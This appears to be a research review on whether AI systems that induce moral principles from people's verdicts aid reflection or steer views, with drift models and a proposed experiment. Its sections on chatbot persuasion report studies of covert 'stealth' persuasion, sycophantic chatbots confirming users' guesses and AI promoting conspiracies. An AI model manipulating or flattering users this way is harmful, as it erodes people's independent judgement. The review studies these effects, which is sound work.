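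False feedback can also alter what people report about an event. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked how much they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses." The researchers secretly altered three of each person's answers, asked the person to justify them, and then gave them a second questionnaire about the film.

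People accepted 39% of the alterations. In 68% of the accepted cases that the researchers could compare, the answer on the second questionnaire had moved in the direction of the alteration. People changed only 19% of the answers that the researchers had not altered.

This difference is large, but the 68% includes people who moved from a definite answer to "don't know", and it rests on only about 40 accepted alterations. The second questionnaire also came minutes after the first and asked what had happened in the film, not what people had answered before. Stille and colleagues therefore show that a false record can change someone's account of an event. It is plausible, but not proven, that a false record would also change their memory of a moral verdict.

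Even people who corrected an altered answer usually didn't return to their original one. Of their corrected marks, 64% had shifted from the original towards the altered answer, 19% had shifted the other way, and 17% matched the original exactly. Someone who corrects an extractor's misreport of their verdict might likewise end up between their original verdict and the misreport.

People can misremember their earlier views without having been misled. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wolfe and Williams, who found that once people's beliefs change, they remember their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who gave up the gift verdict for good reasons could honestly say a month later that they had never approved of white lies. So asking people whether a principle captures what they always thought is a poor test, and researchers need to keep the original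 verdicts.

### Conversations with chatbots

An extractor could also discuss a principle with the person, and several studies have measured how much such conversations change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), language models tried to persuade people to adopt a particular stance on a British political issue. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The conversations had also been 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, so discussing a principle with a chatbot might have more effect than only reading it.

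Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a similar result from the United States. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters almost four points towards him, and a chatbot arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters about 2.3 points towards her. Both effects were weaker a month later but still detectable.

Chatbots may weaken views more easily than they strengthen them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen some participants' views and weaken others'. The conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they strengthened any views. If the same is true of moral views, the right-to-know principle, which agrees with all eight verdicts, might add little lasting confidence. The serious-harm principle could leave a doubt about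 white lies that lasts after the conversation ends.

Whether people know that someone is trying to persuade them also seems to matter, though perhaps not in the way you might expect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

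Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The experiment compares the size of the two effects, not how long they lasted, because the eight weeks were the length of the covert treatment.

Velez and colleagues find this reassuring about politics, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. That reassurance doesn't extend to induced principles, because participants have agreed to consider a moral claim and say whether they accept it, which is much closer to the open conversation. The covert result is more relevant to an assistant that keeps slipping a principle the person has accepted into later chats about other things.

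### Why a lasting change could be either

A change can last even if it didn't come from reflection, as an experiment on counterarguments shows. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people read challenges to their beliefs, and 34 of them rated those beliefs again about seven weeks later.

| What changed people's views | Time until the follow-up | Share of the first change that remained |
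|---|---|---|
| A false record of their answer, which they confirmed (Strandberg and colleagues) | About a week | About half |
| A false record that they also defended (Strandberg and colleagues) | About a week | About two-thirds |
| A persuasive chatbot (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | A month | 36% to 42% |
| Arguments against a political belief (*Neural correlates*) | About seven weeks | About two-thirds |
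| Arguments against a non-political belief (*Neural correlates*) | About seven weeks | About three-fifths |

The delays, subjects and scales differ, so the table can't be used to rank these methods. Still, people given only a false record kept roughly as much of the change after one week as people who had read arguments kept after seven weeks. If someone kept two-thirds of their new view about white lies, researchers couldn't tell from that figure what had produced the view.

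Some false beliefs last much longer than a week. Sivén and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tali Sharot's team led people to believe they had made a subliminally guided choice between holiday destinations. The imaginary choices still affected people's ratings two to three years later. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it after earlier denying it. The researchers looked for effects on behaviour up to four months later.

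A change that fades also doesn't have to come from influence. A person could be persuaded by a sound argument against white lies, forget the argument, and go back to praising ugly scarves out of habit.

### Whether a change survives an explanation

Researchers would learn more by telling people how the extractor produced the principle and then seeing whether they keep it. A month after a person accepted the serious-harm principle, researchers could tell them that they had originally permitted the white lie, and that the right-to-know principle would have fitted all eight of their verdicts. A person who had mainly trusted the extractor should then be less sure, while one who had concluded that small lies make compliments worthless would have little reason to return to their earlier view.

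The closest evidence concerns factual beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued for or against the theory and could substantially raise or lower their belief in it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. But correcting a conspiracy theory can involve supplying better facts as well as exposing the source. A moral principle may have no false fact to correct, so learning where it came from might do less to weaken belief in it.

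What people know about a source can affect how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants read a card revealing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before they talked to it. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 policy issues, whereas a simple label had little effect. People in the test would therefore need to know what the extractor was trying to achieve and which principles it left out.

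Disclosure can also make people reject good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short message calling the model biased against their party made its corrections 28% less persuasive. If someone abandons the serious-harm principle after learning about the extractor, they may have discovered that they never had a reason to accept it, or they may distrust the source. Asking them to judge the reasons again, separately from their source, would help distinguish these explanations.

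A change of view may not come from reflection even if it lasts after the person learns that the extractor could have produced other principles. By the time of the follow-up, they may have defended the principle to friends and thought of their own arguments for it, and those arguments will still seem good to them.

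## Models and simulations of repeated cycles

Someone who has accepted a principle may judge the next set of cases with it in mind. If an extractor then produces a new principle from those verdicts, that principle will partly reflect the extractor's earlier output. After several cycles, the person might hold a well-tested view of their own or just whatever principle the extractor tends to produce.

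Nobody appears to have run repeated cycles with people's moral principles. The evidence comes instead from a mathematical result about learners who learn from one another, from chains of language models, and from experiments in which people repeatedly saw the output of a biased program.

### How the starting verdicts wash out

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how a language changes when each generation learns it from the last. In this process, called iterated learning, a learner hears some sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language, and produces the sentences that the next learner hears. In a repeated cycle, the extractor takes the learner's place and turns verdicts into a principle, and the person who accepts the principle produces the next verdicts.

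Each learner in the model starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to get the posterior, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chance of a learner picking a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever data started the chain.

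This happens because the starting data enter the chain once, while the prior enters at every step. Once the distribution of hypotheses matches the prior, the hypotheses produce the mix of data that the learners expect, and learning from that data produces the same distribution again.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes one hypothesis easier to arrive at than another, including things that aren't beliefs. If the extractor is a language model, its prior would include the effects of its training text, its instructions and any tendency to write short sentences.

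### The gift verdict, cycle by cycle

Suppose an extractor chooses between the serious-harm principle and the right-to-know principle. Seven of the eight verdicts about lying fit both, so only the verdict on the white lie about the gift can distinguish them. The extractor prior is 0.8 for the serious-harm principle, perhaps because its terms are plainer, and 0.2 for the right-to-know principle. The person accepts whichever principle the extractor offers, then judges the white lie again. Their new verdict matches the accepted principle 90% of the time, and the extractor takes the 10% chance of a mismatch into account.

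If the person condemns the white lie, the probability that the extractor offers the serious-harm principle next is:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973

If they permit it, the probability is:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.308

Someone who starts with the right-to-know principle permits the white lie 90% of the time, so their chance of switching to the serious-harm principle in one cycle is about 0.37 (0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308). Someone who starts with the serious-harm principle has about a 0.91 chance of keeping it (0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308).

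After two cycles, the chance that the first person holds the serious-harm principle is 0.37 × 0.91 + 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.57. After five it is 0.77. The chance levels off when as many people leave the principle as join it. If p is the share who hold it, this happens when 0.094p = 0.374(1 − p), which gives p = 0.80. This value is the extractor prior, and the person's original permission for the white lie no longer affects it.

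The limit changes if the extractor sometimes gets the person's first verdict on the gift instead of their latest one. The first verdict always gives a probability of 0.308. If a coin toss decides which verdict the extractor gets in each cycle, the limit satisfies p = 0.5 × 0.308 + 0.5 × (0.906p + 0.374(1 − p)), so p is about 0.46.

These results depend on the extractor sampling from its posterior. With the same numbers, an extractor that always offers the most probable principle would follow the latest verdict, and the limit would be 0.5. Its prior would have no effect up to 0.9, and above that the extractor would offer the serious-harm principle every time. Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in their example with two languages.

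In this model, the chain also stops moving if the person's verdicts always match the principle they hold and the extractor relies on that. The person then never drifts, but they keep the first principle they accept even if it is a poor one.

### Where people depart from the model

Real people can reject a proposed principle, but this changes the limit only if they reject changes in one direction more often than in the other. If someone who holds the right-to-know principle accepts the serious-harm principle only one time in four, but always accepts a move back, the limit falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If they reject three-quarters of changes in both directions, they drift more slowly but the limit is still 0.80.

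Many people may barely change their beliefs in a given round. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people interacted with AI, and found that their reported beliefs often did not change. Some people may have been set in their views, and others may have used the slider coarsely or rounded their answers. Anyone measuring drift over a few cycles would have trouble telling these explanations apart.

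People also remember their earlier verdicts, though not always correctly. Someone who recalls permitting the white lie may permit it again, whatever principle they have since accepted. This works like the coin toss above and pulls the limit back towards their first view.

Most importantly, people bring reasons that came from neither the extractor nor the last round. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, each with two lives and each leaving a message for the next player. The chains improved almost as fast as single players with unlimited lives, because every player learned from the game as well as from the message. A person who thinks of a friend hurt by a white lie can learn from that example in a similar way, but without seeing a score.

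The result may apply to people even though they aren't perfect Bayesians. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners that don't use Bayes' rule, since imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce them. It also cites an experiment in which chains of people learned the relationship between two quantities. Whatever relationship a chain started with, people converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations.

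### Chains of language models

If a chain settles on the learner's prior, researchers can run the chain to find out what that prior is. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task and estimated that the chains settled after 1 to 11 steps.

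When the task was to estimate how often a coin lands heads, chains that started at 30%, 50% or 70% mostly drifted to near 0% or 100%. GPT-4's priors usually resembled those that earlier researchers had found in people, but people overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. An extractor's prior can therefore differ from its user's, and may be more or less accurate.

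Zhu and Griffiths assume that GPT-4 behaves roughly like a Bayesian that samples from its posterior, but the evidence for this is modest. Their recovered priors predicted the model's other judgments about cause and effect with correlations of 0.86 and 0.79, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a prior that treated every possibility as equally likely. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that sample their answers from models that decide deterministically. This difference matters in the gift example, where the same prior leads to a limit of 0.80 with one kind of extractor and 0.50 with the other.

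They didn't test moral principles, but the method would be easy to apply to them. A model could write a principle for some verdicts, a second copy could judge new cases by that principle, and a third could write a principle for those judgments. The principles that kept appearing after a dozen rounds would show which principles the extractor tends to produce when no person can object.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains with whole texts. They passed each of 20 human-written texts along 50 copies of a language model, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They repeated this with six models and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

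To find out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial score:

Final score = I + s × initial score

When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor with strength 1 − s. For example, if I were 0.3 and s were 0.4, the texts' scores would move toward 0.5, and each chain of 50 steps would remove 60% of the remaining distance. Perez and colleagues prefer this description because it doesn't require assuming that language models have priors in the way people do.

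Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. The attractors were strongest when the model could continue the text freely and weakest when it had to rephrase it. This suggests a dilemma in designing an extractor. Asking for a new principle in every cycle gives the model's own tendencies more influence, while asking for only small changes, as PolicyCraft does, preserves the first draft's errors.

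The direction of change also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. Results after one step often predicted later results poorly. On one task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step but considerably more toxic after nine. These models are all old, so the particular attractors have probably changed, but testing an extractor for only one cycle could still miss this kind of problem.

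Adding people may help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only networks lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### People who learn from a biased program

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a small human bias could grow by passing through a program. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

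The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad". Another 50 people judged each group before seeing the program's answer. They chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Because they answered first, the increase came from learning the program's bias rather than copying its answers.

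When people saw other people's answers instead, their judgments didn't measurably change. Both the program's stronger bias and its label seemed to affect people's judgments. People who saw the program's answers but thought they came from a person went from 50.5% to 55%, and people who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI went from 49% to 55%.

The program exaggerated the bias because the training answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot also trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, and it reproduced a bias of 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3% bias, it called every group "more sad", since the bias was the only pattern it could use. This is worrying for moral verdicts, which people often change from one occasion to the next for no clear reason. An extractor could turn a slight bias in someone's inconsistent verdicts into a firm principle.

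An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and working with a biased one shifted their estimates towards its bias. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. So people may be poor judges of how much an extractor has swayed them.

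These experiments show each step of a feedback loop but not a full cycle, because the researchers didn't retrain the program on the judgments it had influenced. The tasks also had right answers, so the researchers could tell learning from distortion, which nobody can do that way for the gift verdict.

### Certainty without movement

An extractor can do harm even if the person's view never changes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) considered a chatbot that produces examples to fit what the user already believes. They proved that Bayesian users would on average get no closer to the truth, while each would grow more confident in their initial idea. The users reason correctly, but they don't know how the chatbot picked the examples.

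In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each round, participants guessed the rule and a chatbot gave them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% |
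| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, except to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

An ordinary chatbot did no better than one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. Random sequences worked best, even better than sequences chosen to disprove their guesses.

In a moral version, an extractor might present the serious-harm principle and then three new cases of lying for profit. The person would condemn all three and feel surer of the principle, although the right-to-know principle condemns them too. A case like the hospital lie to the neighbour would better test the principle, and random selection would turn up such cases more often than an extractor that chose cases to please the person.

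### Many people and one extractor

So far, each person has had their own extractor. If one model instead learns from many people's revised verdicts, those people can influence one another through it even if they never meet. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of loop can leave a whole population stuck with a false belief.

In their model, N − 1 people each make their own noisy measurements of some unknown quantity. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and people update on the announcement as if it were independent evidence. But it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those twice, and the AI then learns from the inflated confidence. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. The group eventually finds the true value if

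(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold it never does, and in the researchers' simulations it became certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. With one person, at least one side would have to give the other more weight than itself, so in this model a private extractor is much safer than a shared one.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 nano. On each of four topics from an online forum, every agent started with an opinion and repeatedly revised it after consulting an "authority" that summarised the agents' own opinions. The agents converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what such trust can lead to, not whether people have it.

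Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. These drops in variety fall far short of lock-in, and the researchers, who aren't sure why they happened, call the evidence preliminary.

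### Drift or a considered view

If most people hold the serious-harm principle after ten cycles, they might all have drifted to the extractor prior, or they might have found the principle convincing after thinking it over. The two explanations predict different patterns in the data.

If people have drifted, where they end up should depend on the extractor and not on where they started. It should also match what the extractor writes when given no verdicts, or verdicts that fit every principle equally well. People with a considered view should keep it when a different extractor is used. They may well still disagree with one another, since even the simulated people in the formal model of reflective equilibrium often reached different equilibria.

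In the gift example, the overall shares settle at 80% and 20%, but about 15% of people still switch principles in every cycle, some in each direction. Someone who has reached a considered view should mostly stop switching and should be able to say what would change their mind. Stability alone doesn't prove that someone has reached a considered view, though, because a person who has stopped paying attention will also stop switching.

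Another clue is whether an observer can predict the changes. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this idea to test language models. If a reasoner's current belief already takes account of everything they know, nobody should be able to predict from that belief alone which way it will move next. The models' beliefs often moved predictably, and where the right answers were known, more predictable movement was associated with lower accuracy. In the gift example, an observer could predict that people who hold the right-to-know principle will, on balance, move away from it. But hasty first verdicts might also change in a predictable direction once people think about them, so this test can raise a suspicion but not confirm it.

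Convergence could also reflect the person's own biases. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish used a person's response on one trial to generate what that person, or someone else, would see on the next, in order to reveal people's biases. A repeated cycle has two sources of bias, the extractor and the person. If extractors with very different priors all lead someone to the same principle, the person's own bias is the more likely explanation.

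### Slowing the drift

The table shows several safeguards applied to the gift example. Each figure is the chance that someone who began with the right-to-know principle holds the serious-harm principle.

| What the extractor works from | After 1 cycle | After 2 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest gift verdict | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The latest or the original verdict, by coin toss | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
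| The latest and the original verdict together | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Latest verdicts on three cases that separate the principles | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| The latest verdict, with a coin toss between two extractors with opposite priors | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Keeping the original verdict in view works best. The limit of 0.31 equals the probability that the extractor would have given the serious-harm principle after seeing only the original verdict, so later cycles add no drift and the extractor's prior affects the result only once.

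New cases slow the drift only if the two principles disagree about them, and they don't change where it ends. If the extractor instead saw one verdict per cycle, on a case drawn at random from the eight, the chance of switching in the first cycle would double to about 0.75, because most verdicts would not help it distinguish between the principles and it would fall back on its prior. Adding more candidate principles may not slow the drift much either. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language evolution in which the number of rounds before a chain stops learning grows only a little faster than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

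Using several extractors moves the limit towards the average of their priors. That helps when the priors are biased in different directions, but models trained on similar text may share the same bias.

It would also help to record which verdicts people gave before they saw any principle. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a loop in which up to three people at a time repeat an AI's report back to it, and measures how far the AI's belief drifts as a result. In much the same way, if someone gives a verdict because they have accepted the serious-harm principle, an extractor that treats the verdict as new evidence for that principle is counting its own suggestion twice.

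Old verdicts can pull people back towards views they have given up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person whose AI assistant keeps a record of their values. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values, and the assistant moves the person a fraction α of the way back towards the record. If nothing else affects them, the record and the person's values meet in between, and the person keeps only λ / (λ + α) of any change they had made. With λ at 0.1 and α at 0.2, someone who had come to reject white lies for good reasons would end up only a third of the way from their old view to their new one.

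By then the record would match the person perfectly, so they would have every reason to trust it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and recommend adapting the strength of the assistant's pull over time. A simpler precaution for induced principles is to let people withdraw an original verdict they reject on reflection and say why, so that the extractor stops using it.

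## Designs that would separate help with reflection from influence

Someone who condemns the white lie about the gift a week after reading the serious-harm principle might have changed their answer anyway. Researchers have to measure how often people change their answers without seeing the principle before they can attribute a changed verdict to it.

### How often verdicts change by themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, swapping the patients' left and right positions and reordering their details so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. In the larger of two studies, 52 people went against their own usual choice 12% to 14%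 of the time on three close calls, and at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs.

The chance that two answers differ is higher than this. Someone who picks patient A 80% of the time will, if asked twice, give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Two answers to the same close call would differ about a fifth of the time, averaged over people as varied as these participants.

These changes don't look like slips. The program asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and they were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. Answers to a repeated pair changed about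 6% to 20% of the time.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a similar result for dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When 288 people judged six of these dilemmas again about a week later, an average of 14% of verdicts switched to the other side of the scale. Just over half of the people reversed at least one verdict.

The researchers then tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons. If they had, their new verdicts should have lasted. But in a third round with 241 of the participants, people who had already changed a verdict were more likely than others to change again. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind. The changes weren't necessarily arbitrary, since people can forget their reasons or go back and forth between two good arguments. Still, a changed verdict is weak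 evidence that someone has reflected.

Agreement with principles isn't much steadier. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) reanalysed a survey in which 127 people rated general moral statements, for example about whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the type of statement, 13% to 20% of ratings reversed over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year.

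Inducing a principle makes the problem worse, because the one verdict that doesn't fit the principle is more likely than the others to be a fluke. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who agree about the other seven lies, 70 usually condemn the white lie about the gift and 30 usually permit it, but each person gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. On the first day, about 36 permit the lie, including ten who usually condemn it. If researchers ask those 36 again, about a third will condemn it, which moves them towards the serious-harm principle although nobody has shown it to them.

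### Building the experiment

Everyone first judges the same 30 cases about lying, which the researchers chose in advance. The extractors work from each person's verdicts on 20 of the cases, and the researchers hold back the other ten.

Two extractors with different priors then each write a principle from the same 20 verdicts. The researchers can check the priors beforehand with chains like those in the iterated-learning studies. For the person in the lying example, extractor A might write the serious-harm principle and extractor B the right-to-know principle.

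The researchers now randomly decide what each person reads:

- Their own principle, induced from their verdicts.
- A stranger's principle. The researchers take these from people who read their own, so that both groups read the same set of principles. A difference in acceptance then can't come from better wording in one group.
- An opposite principle, which an extractor writes after the researchers reverse the person's most debatable verdicts. In the lying example, it could be "Lying is permissible only to spare someone serious suffering." This agrees with the person about the six easiest lies, but permits the lie to the dying patient and condemns the white lie.
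- No principle. The extractors still write principles for these people, but the researchers keep them hidden. The participants spend the same amount of time rereading the cases.

Half of the people who read a principle get one from extractor A and half get one from extractor B, so there are seven groups in all. Everyone who reads a principle sees the same introduction, such as "An AI wrote this principle about lying. You may or may not agree with it."

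Participants accept, amend or reject the principle, and the researchers record their answer to the original wording separately from any amendment. Participants then judge the 30 cases again without seeing their earlier answers. They also judge new cases on which their two induced principles disagree, such as the hospital lie to the neighbour. Three weeks later they judge all the cases again before anyone mentions the principle, and then say whether they still accept it.

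Finally, the researchers explain to each person where the principle came from, including whose verdicts it was based on, what instructions the extractor had, and what the other extractor wrote. The person then says again whether they accept the principle and judges the cases a last time. A randomly chosen part of each group answers before the explanation instead, because some people will change their answers just from being asked again.

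### Four measures

Own-minus-other acceptance is the share of people who accept their own principle minus the share who accept a stranger's. The other three measures take a little more work:

- Change beyond the no-principle group. Among verdicts that conflict with a principle, find the share that people later change to fit it. Then subtract the share that people in the no-principle group change to fit a principle they never saw. In the example above, a third of the white-lie verdicts would have changed anyway.
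- Difference between extractors. Take people who read their own principle, and look only at cases where their two induced principles disagree. Find the share of verdicts that match A's principle among those who read it, and subtract the same share among those who read B's.
- Survival after disclosure. Of the people who still accepted the principle at three weeks, find the share who accept it after the explanation. Compare this with the share who accept it when asked again without one.

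The discovery and influence readings predict different results.

| Measure | If people recognise a view they already held | If the extractor leads them |
|---|---|---|
| Own-minus-other acceptance | Large | Close to zero |
| Change beyond the no-principle group | Larger for their own principle than for a stranger's or an opposite one | About the same whichever principle they read |
| Difference between extractors | Close to zero | Large |
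| Survival after disclosure | About the same as for people simply asked again | Much lower |

A mixed result seems most likely. People might accept their own principles 80% of the time and strangers' principles 60% of the time, but those who read the serious-harm principle might condemn the hospital lie 25 percentage points more often than those who read the right-to-know principle. That would suggest that people's verdicts rule out many principles and the extractor chooses among the rest. Someone could recognise their own view about lying for profit and still have got their view about the neighbour from the extractor.

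Other patterns would stay ambiguous. If people accept strangers' principles as often as their own, the held-back verdicts can help show whether those people share the strangers' views. A person has a good reason to accept a stranger's principle if it predicts those verdicts as well as their own principle does.

People might also accept an opposite principle, change their verdicts to fit it, and keep it after the explanation. None of the four measures can show whether they found it more convincing than their own or just grew attached to it over three weeks.

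A large difference between extractors is also hard to interpret when people had no settled view, because the extractor then shaped their opinion of the hospital lie without overriding an earlier one. Researchers could ask people about some of the cases twice before they read any principle. This would show whose views were unsettled, and the researchers could then check whether the difference comes mainly from those people.

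### How many people it would take

The researchers need about 82 people per group to distinguish an acceptance rate of 80% from one of 60%, again for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. They need about 294 per group to distinguish 80% from 70%. With seven groups, the totals are 574 and 2,058 people.

Many people will also drop out. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* started with 461 participants and had usable answers from 241 after three rounds. At that rate, the smaller version of the experiment would need about 1,100 recruits and the larger one over 3,900.

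Measuring changes of verdict takes more participants than measuring acceptance, because only people whose principle conflicts with one of their verdicts count. If a third of the conflicting verdicts change without the person reading the principle, and reading it raises the share to 54%, each group needs about 96 people with a conflict. If only half of participants have a conflict, each group needs about 192 people. A good extractor raises that number further, because its principles conflict with fewer verdicts.

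Researchers can use fewer participants by pooling data from the two extractors when they calculate own-minus-other acceptance. They can't pool the data when they compare the extractors with each other, so that comparison should determine the size of the groups that read their own principles.

### Threats to the result

An opposite principle may be too easy to reject as a decoy, while a stranger's principle may be too close to the person's own view. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's kidney choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed on 80% to 83% of possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on only slightly fewer, 73% to 78%. Using both kinds of decoy would give researchers an easy test and a hard one.

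Participants may also change their answers because they think the researchers want them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tried to prevent this by not drawing attention to the values behind a chatbot's arguments. But it also asked participants "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures", which could suggest that a change would be welcome.

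In the proposed experiment, every group judges the cases again, so everyone is under some pressure to reconsider. The pressure isn't equal, though, because people who have just read a principle can see which answer it favours. The follow-up should therefore mix the lying cases with unrelated ones, and a different research team could send the invitation. Previous experience of similar experiments matters too. None of the 165 participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reported having taken part in an experiment on conformity or deception, which should have made them less suspicious.

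A principle can look accurate because someone has chosen the verdicts to suit it. If people know a principle is coming, they may tidy their answers in advance. Researchers could also leave out awkward cases, or let the extractor ignore them. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the cases and the held-back set before anyone answers. They should also ask whether each case involves a lie, since people can make a principle fit by deciding it doesn't apply.

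More consistent verdicts also aren't necessarily better ones. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that the half of participants with the steadiest answers tended to base their choices on fewer factors as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and ignored the rest, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. Someone who applies the serious-harm principle mechanically to all 30 cases will become very consistent without having thought about any of them, so none of the four measures counts consistency as a success.

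The last problem is that telling people a stranger's principle is their own would deceive them, and such false feedback can have lasting effects. The neutral introduction avoids this. To test the effect of the words "your principle", the researchers could compare two groups of people who all read their own principle, one group with those words and the other with the neutral introduction.

Even so, some participants would spend three weeks with a principle that the researchers chose because it conflicts with their views. Before people agree to take part, the researchers should tell them that some information will be withheld until the end. The opposite principles shouldn't defend cruelty or encourage anyone to harm themselves. The researchers should also send the full explanation to people who drop out, who could be almost half of the sample and otherwise wouldn't learn where the principle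 came from.

### Recent experiments by this standard

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the whole design, but several used parts of it. For example, Yun and colleagues included decoys in their blind comparisons, but they were testing recognition, not whether people changed their verdicts.

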